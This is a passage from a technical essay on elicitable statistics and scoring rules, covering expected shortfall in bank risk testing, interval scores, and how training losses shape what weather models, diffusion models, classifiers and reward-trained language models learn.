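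In general, the variance of a mixture is the average of the two variances plus a term that grows with the distance between the means. The same pair of certain outcomes also shows that no loss can elicit, on its own, the entropy, which rises from 0 to 0.69 nats in the mixture, or the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, which rises from 0 to 1. A loss can elicit both quantiles, however.

The proof assumes that the loss compares the report with one outcome. Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, mention losses that use several independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between two such outcomes has the variance as its average, so squared loss on that quantity elicits the variance. This method doesn't work for a one-off event, which has only one outcome.

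Passing the test does not guarantee that a feature is elicitable. The mode passes, but no loss function makes it the best prediction. For single-number features that change continuously with the distribution, passing is enough to show that they are elicitable, under some further conditions.

### Asking for two numbers

The variance is the mean of Y² minus the square of the mean of Y. Both means are elicitable, so a forecaster can report them together, as r₁ and r₂, under the loss

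(r₁ − y)² + (r₂ − y²)².

In the repair example, the best reports are 3.45 and 30.75, which give a variance of 30.75 − 3.45², or 18.85. The forecaster can also report the mean m and the variance v directly, substituting v + m² for r₂. *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) treats the pair this way, using another result of Osband's.

This loss is awkward in practice. Its second term contains the fourth power of the outcome, so extreme outcomes dominate it, and its expected value is infinite for some distributions that have a perfectly good variance. The log loss of a normal distribution works better. If the forecaster reports a mean m and a variance v, it is

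L(m, v, y) = ½ ln(2πv) + (y − m)²/(2v).

Suppose the outcome has mean μ and a finite variance σ² above zero, but need not be normal. By the earlier result for squared loss, the expected value is

½ ln(2πv) + [σ² + (μ − m)²]/(2v).

For any v, this expression is smallest at m = μ. With m = μ, its derivative with respect to v is (v − σ²)/(2v²), which is negative below σ² and positive above it, so the best v is σ². The argument uses only the mean and variance of the distribution, not its shape.

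For the repair time, the best report is again a mean of 3.45 and a variance of 18.85. A normal distribution with these values would give a 21% probability to negative repair times, so its shape is wrong even though its mean and variance are correct. A wrong mean also inflates the variance. If the forecaster had to report m = 1, the best v would be 18.85 + 2.45², or 24.85.

Frongillo and Kash prove a general theorem behind this example: the smallest expected value of a loss can be elicited together with the report that achieves it. Take any loss L(a, y) and ask for both a report a and a number r, which should be the expected loss of a. Choose an increasing, strictly concave function H with slope h, and use the loss

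H(r) + h(r)[L(a, y) − r].

For a fixed a with expected loss E, the average of this is the height at E of the tangent to H at r. As with the concave curves behind proper scoring rules, the best r is E, which makes the average H(E). Since H is increasing, the forecaster should also choose the a with the smallest E.

With squared loss and H(r) = ln r, this gives the normal log loss, apart from a constant and a factor of 2. With absolute loss, it gives the median and the average distance from the median, which are 1 day and 3.25 days in the repair example. With zero-one loss, it gives the most probable value and the probability that this value is wrong, here 0 days and 0.60. A suitable loss for that pair is 1 for a wrong answer, plus the squared error of the stated probability of being wrong.

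### Counting the numbers a feature needs

The *elicitation complexity* of a feature is the smallest number of values a forecaster must report, under a single loss, so that the feature can be calculated from them. The definition needs a restriction because one real number can encode a whole distribution in its digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore require the reported values to be identifiable, as in the earlier result on the mode.

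The variance has complexity 2. Suppose one elicitable number were enough to calculate it. Two distributions with the same number would have the same variance, and by Osband's test their mixture would too. But mixing two distributions with equal variances and different means gives a larger variance, so the two would also need the same mean. The number would then determine both the mean and the variance, which a single identifiable number can't do unless the range of possible distributions is very narrow.

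A feature that fails Osband's test may still need only one number. The square of the mean fails because an outcome certain to be −1 and one certain to be 1 both have a squared mean of 1, while an even mixture of the two has a squared mean of 0. Its complexity is still 1, because it can be computed from the mean. At the other extreme, the entropy of a distribution over n values has complexity n − 1, the same as the whole distribution. The repair time has four possible values, so learning its entropy requires asking for three numbers, which already determine all four probabilities.

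### Expected shortfall

Banks and insurers care most about bad outcomes. The *expected shortfall* at level α, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At level 0.5, the worst half of the repair distribution consists of the 0.30 probability at 10 days, the 0.15 at 2 days and 0.05 of the probability at 1 day. The expected shortfall is (0.30 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 1)/0.5, or 6.7 days.

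The tail average fails Osband's test, as Gneiting showed with an example like this one. One repair takes 0 days with probability 0.5, and 2 or 10 days with probability 0.25 each. Another takes 4 or 6 days with equal probability. The worst half averages 6 days for each repair. In an even mixture of the two, it averages 6.5 days, because some of the 4-day repairs replace the 2-day repairs in the worst half.

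Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that expected shortfall is nevertheless elicitable together with the quantile at the same level, provided the mean is finite and the quantile is unique. Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that such pairs are generally not jointly elicitable unless, like the mean and variance, they can be converted into features that are elicitable separately.

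The theorem about smallest expected losses explains why the pair works. Consider this loss for a reported quantile q:

ℓ(q, y) = q + max(y − q, 0)/(1 − α).

The loss ℓ(q, y) is pinball loss divided by 1 − α, plus the outcome y, so its best report is the α-quantile. Its smallest expected value is the expected shortfall, which is that quantile plus the average excess over it in the worst 1 − α of cases. For the repair time at level 0.5, this is 1 + 2.85/0.5, or 6.7 days again. Expected shortfall is related to the quantile as the variance is to the mean, a parallel that *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) also draws. If the expected shortfall e is positive, one loss that scores q and e together is ln e + ℓ(q, y)/e.

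This loss does not split into one part for q and another for e, and Fissler and Ziegel show that, under some regularity conditions, no suitable loss does. So we can compare two forecasters' pairs of forecasts, but not their expected shortfall forecasts alone. The forecaster with the better shortfall forecast may still receive a worse score because of a poor quantile forecast.

### Testing banks' risk models

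The result mattered to bank regulators because the Basel accords, the international banking standards, were replacing value at risk with expected shortfall as the main measure of market risk. Value at risk is a quantile of a portfolio's losses. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, give the standard levels as 99% for value at risk and 97.5% for expected shortfall. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal at these levels, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean.

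A regulator can check a 99% value at risk by counting how often losses exceed it, which should happen on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. A regulator who has only expected shortfall forecasts cannot check them this way. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) also concluded that one could not test these forecasts against a benchmark model by comparing average scores, because no loss function was available for expected shortfall.

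Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) point out in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* that testing whether a model is correct does not require elicitability, but comparing two models does. The joint loss makes this comparison possible. The regulator averages the loss over the test period for the bank's model and for a standard model, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The bank's model goes in a green zone if it is significantly better, a red zone if it is significantly worse, and a yellow zone otherwise. Whether yellow counts as a pass depends on who bears the burden of proof. A strict regulator would make the bank show that its model is better, much as drug companies must show that a new medicine works.

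A simulation shows why it helps to compare a bank's model with a standard one. Each day's return is normal with variance 1, around a mean that changes from day to day. One model uses the current mean, while a cruder one uses only the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. When the bank had the better model, both the traditional and the comparative tests put it in the green zone in 87% to 94% of 10,000 runs. When the bank had the cruder model, the traditional tests still tended to accept it, even though the standard model was better. The cruder model's risk figures are right on average over many days, so a test of correctness is unlikely to reject it.

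Nolde and Ziegel recommend adding comparative tests to the traditional ones, because a bank that only has to pass a correctness test has little reason to make its forecasts more accurate. Comparative tests can't replace the traditional ones, since a poor model may beat a worse standard. The regulator also has to choose one of many joint losses, and the choice can affect the ranking.

*Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) points out that most tests of expected shortfall need information that banks don't have to report to regulators, and proposes tests that use only the shortfall forecasts and the actual returns. Another option is to use expectiles, which are elicitable on their own but hard to interpret. They also satisfy the usual requirement that merging two portfolios should never increase the total risk, which value at risk can violate.

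### Intervals

A forecaster who reports an interval from a to b usually says how often the outcome should fall inside it. Let β be the share that should fall outside, so that β is 0.2 for an 80% interval. The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, is the width plus a penalty for a miss:

S(a, b, y) = (b − a) + (2/β) max(a − y, 0) + (2/β) max(y − b, 0).

This is the sum of two pinball losses, one for a as the β/2-quantile and one for b as the (1 − β/2)-quantile, multiplied by 2/β. The best endpoints are therefore these two quantiles, which form the *central interval*. When the distribution is continuous, this interval leaves equal probability below and above it.

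Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) show in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that many other losses also give the central interval. Among those built from two quantile losses, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses on both sides alike and doesn't change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount. Several large forecasting competitions have used versions of the interval score.

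When there are only a few possible outcomes, central intervals with different chances of containing the outcome can have the same expected score. In one of Brehmer and Gneiting's examples, the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Four 80% intervals, from [1, 2] to [0, 3], all have an expected score of 3, but their chances of containing the outcome range from 0.8 to 1.

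Many people would prefer the shortest interval with the required coverage. For the repair time, the shortest 70% interval runs from 0 to 2 days, while the central one runs from 0 to 10. The central interval has the better expected interval score, 10 compared with 18, because a 10-day repair falls 8 days outside the short interval.

No loss gives the shortest interval for every distribution. Suppose F and G each spread 20% of their probability evenly between 2 and 5. F spreads the other 80% evenly between 0 and 1, while G spreads it evenly between 0 and 2. The shortest 80% interval is then [0, 1] for F and [0, 2] for G. If a tiny share of G is mixed into F, [0, 1] contains slightly less than 80% of the probability, so the shortest 80% interval jumps to [0, 2]. But the expected loss of each interval changes only slightly, so if [0, 1] had a clearly lower expected loss than [0, 2] under F, it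 still does under the mixture.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend the negative result to counts and to a much wider range of continuous distributions, but leave open whether it holds for mixtures of normal distributions. If a density is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest interval is also the central one, so the interval score elicits it.

The forecaster can instead fix the length and look for the most probable interval. Zero-one loss with a tolerance window elicits this interval, as it did the modal midpoint. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that essentially no other loss works for all distributions, whereas the mean and the quantiles each have a large family of losses. Since the length is fixed in advance, the interval shows where the outcome is likely to be but not how uncertain the forecaster is. The probability of a miss, meaning that the outcome falls outside the interval, measures that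 uncertainty. It is also the smallest expected value of this loss, so by Frongillo and Kash's theorem a loss can elicit the interval and this probability together. For intervals two days long, the owner of the broken machine would report 0 to 2 days and a 0.30 probability of a miss.

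## What does a network learn from its training loss?

Unlike the forecasters discussed so far, a neural network doesn't start with a predictive distribution. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the average loss over past cases, each with an input x and the outcome y that followed. If the network is flexible enough and has enough data, its output at each input approaches the Bayes-optimal prediction for the training loss. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore learn to make different predictions if their losses differ.

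### From average loss to the best prediction

Suppose the workshop has thousands of repair records, each showing whether the part was in stock. A network trained with squared loss takes that fact as input and outputs a number of days. Each record with the part in stock pulls the output r towards its repair time y, with a strength proportional to the distance between them. The pulls cancel when r is the average of those repair times, which is close to 0.64 days with this many records. For a missing part, training moves the output to 10 days. The proportions of repair times in the records take the place of probabilities, which the network never receives.

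The same reasoning works for other losses. As the number of records n grows, the average loss of any given predictor f approaches its expected loss:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) → E[L(f(X), Y)].

The predictor with the smallest expected loss is f*, which chooses the prediction that minimizes expected loss at each input. Waghmare and Ziegel give a version for predicted distributions, in which a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the only way to minimize its average over random inputs is to report the true distribution of Y at almost every input. Log loss and CRPS are both strictly proper, so they have the same target, although they can give different estimates when data are limited.

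Real networks fall short of f* for several reasons. Write R(f) for the expected loss of a predictor f. Let f_C be the best predictor that the network can represent, f_n the one with the lowest average loss on the n records, and f_T the one that training actually reaches. Then

R(f_T) − R(f*) = [R(f_C) − R(f*)] + [R(f_n) − R(f_C)] + [R(f_T) − R(f_n)].

The three differences measure, in order, the limits of the network, the limits of the data and incomplete optimisation. Limited data can make predictions for new cases worse even when the training loss is zero. If the input includes each customer's name, a flexible network can memorise every repair time, and it will predict 10 days for anyone whose last repair took 10 days. Stopping training early can prevent some of this memorisation, so incomplete optimisation sometimes improves predictions for new cases.

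### A target with two values

Suppose the outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input gives no hint about which. Under squared loss, the expected loss of an output r is

½(r − 1)² + ½(r + 1)² = r² + 1.

If the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a network trained on squared error learns to output 0, the mean, even though 0 never occurs. Always predicting +1 would be exactly right half the time, but its expected loss is 2 instead of 1. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, note that training on absolute error gives the median. Here every number from −1 to 1 is a median, so training could stop at any of them.

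To learn both values, the network needs an output that can represent both. Engineers can divide the range from −1 to 1 into ten bins, have the network output a probability for each bin, and train it with log loss. The best output gives probability 0.5 to each of the two outermost bins and has an expected loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Spreading the probability evenly over all ten bins would give a loss of 2.30 nats. Language models learn to predict text in the same way, with a vocabulary of words and word fragments in place of the bins.

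A network trained with log loss can predict the two peaks only if its output can represent them. If it can output only the mean and variance of a normal distribution, training with log loss gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The predicted density is then highest at 0, midway between the only two possible outcomes.

### Why weather models blurred storms

Weather forecasting shows the same effect. Many machine-learned weather models use the recent state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then use that prediction as the next input. The first generation, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast, mostly learned by minimising squared error. Small differences in today's weather grow quickly, so today's measurements are compatible with many different states next week. For example, a storm might reach the coast in any of several places. The average of these possible states is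 a wide, weak storm, much as the average of +1 and −1 is 0.

Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short calculation. Suppose a weather feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the forecast has standard deviation s and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is smallest at s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, the best forecast has only 60% of the natural variation. Its expected squared error is 0.64, while a forecast with realistic variation would have 0.80. Meteorologists call this the "double penalty", because a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is wrong both where it predicted the storm and where the storm occurred. Fine details become unpredictable sooner than large weather systems, so they fade first, and the blur spreads to larger features as the forecast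 looks further ahead.

In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove that the best forecast under squared error loses exactly the variance that the starting state cannot predict, whatever the design of the network. They then ran ten weather models from 30 starting dates across all four seasons. The seven models trained on squared error lost fine detail. By day 5, their forecasts typically had less than half the real variation at wavelengths of around 500 km, and by day 15 the same was true at around 1,300 km. The three models trained on CRPS or by a generative method kept their fine detail, though one of them had too much of it. The ten models also differed in size, data and training procedure, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

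Subich and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the loss of a single model. They continued training an already trained GraphCast with a loss that, at each spatial scale, scores the amount of variation separately from its correlation with the truth. In the calculation above, the best standard deviation under such a loss is 1, however low the correlation. The extra training took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. Both versions predicted the position of Hurricane Ian to within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original predicted an unrealistically weak storm. Across the 2022 season, the new version predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better and their position equally well.

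The researchers report that the model's effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different faults. At 1,250 km the original had lost a quarter of the real variance, while at 160 km the new version starts to have more variance than the real atmosphere. The new version's forecast looks realistic, but it is still a single forecast, so it doesn't show where else the storm might go.

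### Training on CRPS

Another way to avoid the blur is to train the network to produce many different forecasts, which meteorologists call an ensemble. The network receives random numbers along with the weather, and different numbers lead to different forecasts. During training it makes as few as two forecasts for each case. With two forecasts, the loss is their average distance from the truth minus half the distance between them, which is an estimate of CRPS.

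For the outcome that is +1 or −1, two forecasts of 0 have a loss of 1. If each forecast is instead +1 or −1 at random, its average distance from the truth is 1, and the average distance between the two forecasts is also 1. The loss subtracts half the distance between the forecasts, so the expected loss is 0.5. The network therefore gets a lower loss by imitating the spread of possible outcomes than by predicting their average.

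The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built such a model, described in *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares the model's 50-member ensembles with those of ECMWF's physics-based system from February to September 2024. For most variables above the surface, the new model's scores were 5% to 20% better, and its forecasts showed no visible blurring after ten days. It was worse high in the atmosphere, where the loss gave errors little weight, and for some variables its forecasts were too spread out. The ensemble version, which produces 51 forecasts at a time, became operational on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025).

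Google DeepMind's model FGN uses the same loss. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the company's earlier ensemble model, GenCast. Both models produced ensembles of 56 forecasts for 2023, a year excluded from FGN's training. FGN had a better CRPS for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, by 6.5% on average. Its predictions of cyclone tracks three to five and a half days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's predictions made a day closer to the event. FGN is larger and uses shorter time steps, so some of the gain may not come from the loss. But a simplified version, with a single network of about GenCast's size, still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

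These results are surprising because FGN's loss scores each location separately. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, either +1 in both or −1 in both. A model that draws a value for each town independently has the same CRPS at each town as a perfect model, but half of its forecasts give the towns opposite weather. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not rule out such a model, but they suggest that the network's design does, because all the randomness in each forecast step comes from 32 numbers that affect the whole globe at once. With so few sources of variation, the easiest way for the network to get each location right may be to learn how locations vary together.

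A Norwegian study supports the idea that the loss alone is not enough. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid* (Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues, 2025) compares three related models of Nordic weather with grid points 2.5 km apart. The model trained on squared error smeared separate rain showers into wide areas of light rain. The model trained on CRPS at each point placed heavy showers better but added grainy noise. The third model was trained on CRPS both at each point and on the waves that make up each weather map, which depend on many points at once. Its rain showers looked much more realistic. Unlike FGN, the two CRPS models received separate random numbers for each part of the map. The grainy model also had less training than the third, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

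From April 2025 to March 2026, the third model's CRPS was 13% better for temperature and 10% better for air pressure than that of the physics-based system that Nordic forecasters use. For wind and rain the difference was less than 1%, and the range of its forecasts was too narrow. ECMWF upgraded its own ensemble model in May 2026, and its newsletter describes the new version's loss as "multi-scale".

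### How squared loss can produce sharp images

Diffusion models, which generate many of today's AI images, seem to contradict this account. Most of them learn by minimising squared error, yet their images are sharp. *GenCast* (2023) uses a diffusion model to forecast the weather, and its forecasts don't blur as GraphCast's do.

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a real image y and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, which gives x = y + noise. The network receives x and σ and predicts y. Under squared loss, its best output is again a mean, E[Y | x], taken over the images that could have produced x. When the noise is heavy, many different images are plausible and their mean is blurry, but as the noise gets lighter, only images close to the original remain plausible, so the mean becomes sharp.

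Let p_σ(x) be the density of noisy images. The mean then satisfies

E[Y | x] = x + σ² ∇ ln p_σ(x),

where ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of the steepest increase. For a single number, the proof takes one step. The noisy density p_σ(x) averages the normal density around y over all possible values of y. Differentiating that normal density with respect to x multiplies it by (y − x)/σ², so the slope of p_σ at x is

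p_σ(x) × (E[Y | x] − x)/σ².

Dividing by p_σ(x) and rearranging gives the formula. So a network that has learned the mean for every noisy input has also learned the gradient of the log density, and this gradient determines the whole distribution. Learning the gradient is called score matching, which Waghmare and Ziegel describe as equivalent to minimising the Hyvärinen score.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and removes it gradually. At each step the network predicts the mean, and the sampler moves only part of the way towards it before the network predicts again. For the outcome that is +1 or −1, the mean is tanh(x/σ²). The table shows the steps of a sampler that starts at x = 1 with a noise level of 2. Each of the first three steps halves both the noise level and the distance to the predicted mean, and the last step moves x all the way to the predicted mean.

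| Noise level σ | Current value x | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | – |

A sampler that starts at −1 goes through the same values with a minus sign and ends at −1. Starting values above and below zero are equally likely, so half of the samples end at each outcome and none at 0. A sampler that went straight to the predicted mean from very heavy noise would produce a blur of the two outcomes, such as 0.05 when σ = 10 and x = 5. The network trained with squared loss still predicts means, but the random start and repeated predictions turn them into a sample from the distribution.

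Diffusion models are slow because each forecast takes many steps, usually 10 to 100 according to Nordhagen and colleagues, while a model trained on CRPS needs only one. Although FGN is larger than GenCast, it produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster. ECMWF reports that its CRPS model was also more accurate than diffusion models in its tests. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) combines the two approaches by using CRPS as the loss to train a network to remove noise, and the resulting model still needs only one step per forecast. Ordinary CRPS training is the special case in which the noise hides the future weather completely, so the network predicts from past weather alone.

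### Hinge loss and logistic loss

Classifiers also learn different things from different losses. Suppose the label y is +1 for a long repair and −1 for a short one, and the network outputs a number s whose sign is its answer. Counting mistakes would be the natural loss, but small changes in the parameters usually leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so the optimiser gets no guidance. Engineers therefore use smoother substitutes. Two common ones are

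hinge loss: max(0, 1 − ys), and logistic loss: ln(1 + exp(−ys)).

Let p be the probability of a long repair. For s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2p)s.

This is a straight line in s, so the best output is at one end, +1 if p is above one half and −1 if it is below. (Going beyond either end only raises the expected loss.) The best output therefore reveals which class is more likely and nothing else. Logistic loss is the log loss of a forecast that gives a long repair the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Its best output makes this probability equal to p, so

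s = ln[p/(1 − p)],

which is called the log odds.

In the repair example, p is 0.30, and the best output is −1 under hinge loss and −0.85 under logistic loss. If p were 0.01, the best output would still be −1 under hinge loss, but it would be −4.60 under logistic loss. This difference matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as in the earlier case where the owner should say "long" whenever p is above 0.25. The log odds at that threshold are −1.10, so the owner can choose correctly in both cases from the logistic output, but not from the hinge output, which is the same in both.

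Hinge loss is the standard loss for support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier before deep learning. It is zero for cases that the classifier already gets right by a wide enough margin, so the solution depends on only some of the training cases. This is useful if users need only a label and all mistakes are equally bad.

### Training on simulated data

A network trained with log loss can also learn to do Bayesian statistics. A *prior-fitted network* learns posterior predictive probabilities from simulations, without computing the integrals that define them. In the earlier coin example, the posterior predictive probability of another head after three heads in a row was 4/5.

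Suppose engineers simulate a million coins. For each one, they draw a chance of heads uniformly between 0 and 1 and toss the coin four times. The network takes the first three tosses as input and predicts the fourth under log loss. About 250,000 of the coins start with three heads, and about 200,000 of these land heads again. The best output after three heads is therefore 0.8, which is the posterior predictive probability. The earlier argument about predictors also applies when the input is a whole data set, here the three tosses.

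The best-known network of this kind, TabPFN, makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital's patient records. It was trained on millions of simulated tables. Given a real table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the missing outcomes, without further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods did after four hours of tuning.

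The simulations act as the prior, so a network trained only on nearly fair coins would give wrong estimates for a coin that always lands heads. More simulations of the same kind would not correct this.

### When the model cannot represent the truth

A *misspecified* model cannot represent the true distribution at any setting of its parameters. Losses with the same best prediction can then produce different fitted models. Suppose the input x is 1, 2 or 3 equally often and the mean outcome is x², but the model can only predict bx, a straight line through the origin. The table compares three Bregman losses, all of which have the mean as their best prediction.

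| Loss | Best slope b | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 2.57 | 2.57 | 7.71 |
| Bregman loss with φ(t) = t log t | 2.33 | 2.33 | 7.00 |
| Bregman loss with φ(t) = −log t | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

Squared loss gives the most weight to the large error at x = 3. The loss built from −log t depends only on the ratio of outcome to prediction, so it gives the small outcome at x = 1 as much weight as the one at x = 3. A model that could also use x² would learn the true means under all three losses.

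The compromise also depends on how often each input occurs. If 80% of the cases had x = 1 and 10% had each of the other two values, the best slope under squared loss would fall from 2.57 to 2.05, even though the relation between input and outcome was unchanged. If the model were flexible enough to match every mean, the frequencies would affect only how quickly it learned each one.

Misspecification can also make a Bayesian forecaster fail, no matter how much data arrives. Grünwald and Langford construct such a case in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. A forecaster has to predict a label that is 0 or 1 and can choose from infinitely many classifiers. One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, at random. The others are all bad, and in one version they are each wrong 35% of the time. In that version, 70% of cases are hard, and each bad classifier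 is equally likely to be right or wrong on a hard case, independently of the others. The bad classifiers are all right on the easy cases.

The forecaster wrongly assumes that each classifier has the same error rate in every case. After 100 cases, about 70 of them hard, a given bad classifier has about a 1 in 2⁷⁰ chance of having made no mistakes. But the list is endless, so some bad classifier among roughly the first 2⁷⁰ will have a perfect record by luck. The prior probability of the kth classifier falls only about as fast as 1/k, so this lucky classifier starts with a prior of about 1 in 2⁷⁰ and then fits the labels perfectly. The good classifier starts with a much larger prior, but it has made about 20 mistakes. With an error rate of 20%, it gives the observed labels a probability of about 1 in 2⁷².

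Ignoring some smaller terms, the lucky classifier therefore has the higher posterior probability, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. Any one lucky classifier soon does worse on new cases, but others further down the list take its place. Even when the forecaster averages over all the classifiers, its error rate stays at about 35%. Grünwald and Langford show that when the best possible error rate is 20%, this construction can raise the forecaster's to almost 36%.

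This can happen because Bayesian averaging guarantees a good log loss but not a low error rate. In the long run, the forecaster's average log loss is no worse than the good classifier's, which is 0.72 bits. Every mistake adds at least 1 bit to the total loss, because the forecaster gave the true label a probability of one half or less, so the guarantee only limits the long-run error rate to at most 72%. If one of the candidates had the right probabilities, a good enough log loss would also lead to the right decisions, but here none does.

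Grünwald and Langford point out that their result covers only one common way of turning classifiers into probabilities, and that Bayesian methods converge under fairly broad conditions, even with some misspecified models. They also prove that a different method succeeds in their example, with an error rate that approaches 20% as the data accumulate. This method picks the classifier with the lowest upper bound on its error rate, calculated from the classifier's record on the data and its prior probability.

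## What does rewarding only correct answers do to a language model?

A language model first learns to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text under log loss, so it learns how often each token follows a given passage. The log losses of the tokens in a continuation add up to the log loss of the whole continuation, so the model also learns a distribution over continuations. If people answer a question in three different ways, a well-trained model that samples each token according to its predicted probability gives the three answers about as often as people do.

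Developers often train the model further with rewards. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks them, giving each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards for the group and lowers the probability of the rest. This makes models better at maths and programming, but the reward has a very different optimum from log loss.

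### Why a single answer earns the most

Suppose a question has three plausible answers, which are right with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The answer to a maths problem is fixed, so these probabilities describe what the model can tell: among questions that look alike to it, the first kind of answer is right 40% of the time. If the model gives answer a with probability q(a), and that answer is right with probability p(a), the expected reward is

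Σ q(a) p(a).

A model that samples its answers in proportion to p earns an average reward of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345, while a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.40. The owner of the broken machine had the same incentive under the improper scoring rule that set the reward equal to the reported probability, and did best by claiming to be certain.

The expected reward is linear in q. Moving 0.01 of probability from the second answer to the first adds 0.0005, however much has already moved, so the expected reward keeps rising until the first answer has all the probability. Under log loss, each further move gains less, and the gains stop when q equals p. A reward for correctness is 1 minus zero-one loss, so the best prediction is the mode.

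### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many developers add a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Let π be the starting model's distribution over answers and r(a) the expected reward of answer a. Training then maximises

Σ q(a) r(a) − β D(q‖π),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best q is. Write r(a) as β ln exp(r(a)/β), and the two terms combine into

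β Σ q(a) ln[π(a) exp(r(a)/β)/q(a)].

Let Z be the sum of π(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all answers, and define the distribution q\*(a) = π(a) exp(r(a)/β)/Z. The objective equals β ln Z − β D(q‖q\*). The first term does not depend on q, and the divergence is zero only when q equals q\*. The best compromise is therefore the starting probability times exp(r(a)/β), rescaled to add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

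The table shows the result if the starting model gives the three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.348 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.372 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.400 |

A strong penalty keeps the spread of answers and gives up most of the extra reward. A weak one does the reverse.

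### When several answers are right

Some questions have many right answers. A map may have six valid colourings, and hundreds of different programs can solve the same task. Every right answer gets a reward of 1, so a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that uses them all. The reward alone does not push a model to drop any of them.

Training still tends to drop some right answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to a feedback loop. The model can learn only from answers it samples, so a right answer that it samples more often gets more reinforcement and becomes even more likely. In their idealised model of training, the logarithm of the ratio between two right answers' probabilities q₁ and q₂ grows at the rate (q₁ − q₂)(1 − R), where R is the share of the model's answers that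 are right.

Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.20, and a wrong answer 0.40. Under these equations, when the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01, the correct ones are at about 0.88 and 0.11, so their ratio has grown from 2:1 to 8:1. The lost diversity is hard to recover because a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 samples, and nothing reinforces it in the other groups.

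In theory the penalty prevents this. Two right answers have the same factor exp(1/β), so the ideal distribution keeps their ratio at 2 to 1, even when β is tiny. Dymetman explains that real models can still collapse because a network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training selects among imperfect ones. In one of his examples, the starting model gives three right answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One candidate is right 93% of the time and nearly keeps these proportions, while another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. The second candidate scores better when β is below about 0.06. Some developers also omit the penalty because it slows learning on long chains of reasoning.

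Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by the estimated probability of the answer that earned it, which cancels the advantage of common answers. In a test on a grid with four equally good end points, ordinary training settled on one of them and the corrected version found all four. But the correction can lower the average reward when only one answer is right. If three answers have chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right, corrected training is stable when the model gives them in those proportions. This again earns 0.345, less than the 0.40 from always giving the most likely answer.

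### How much variety do models lose?

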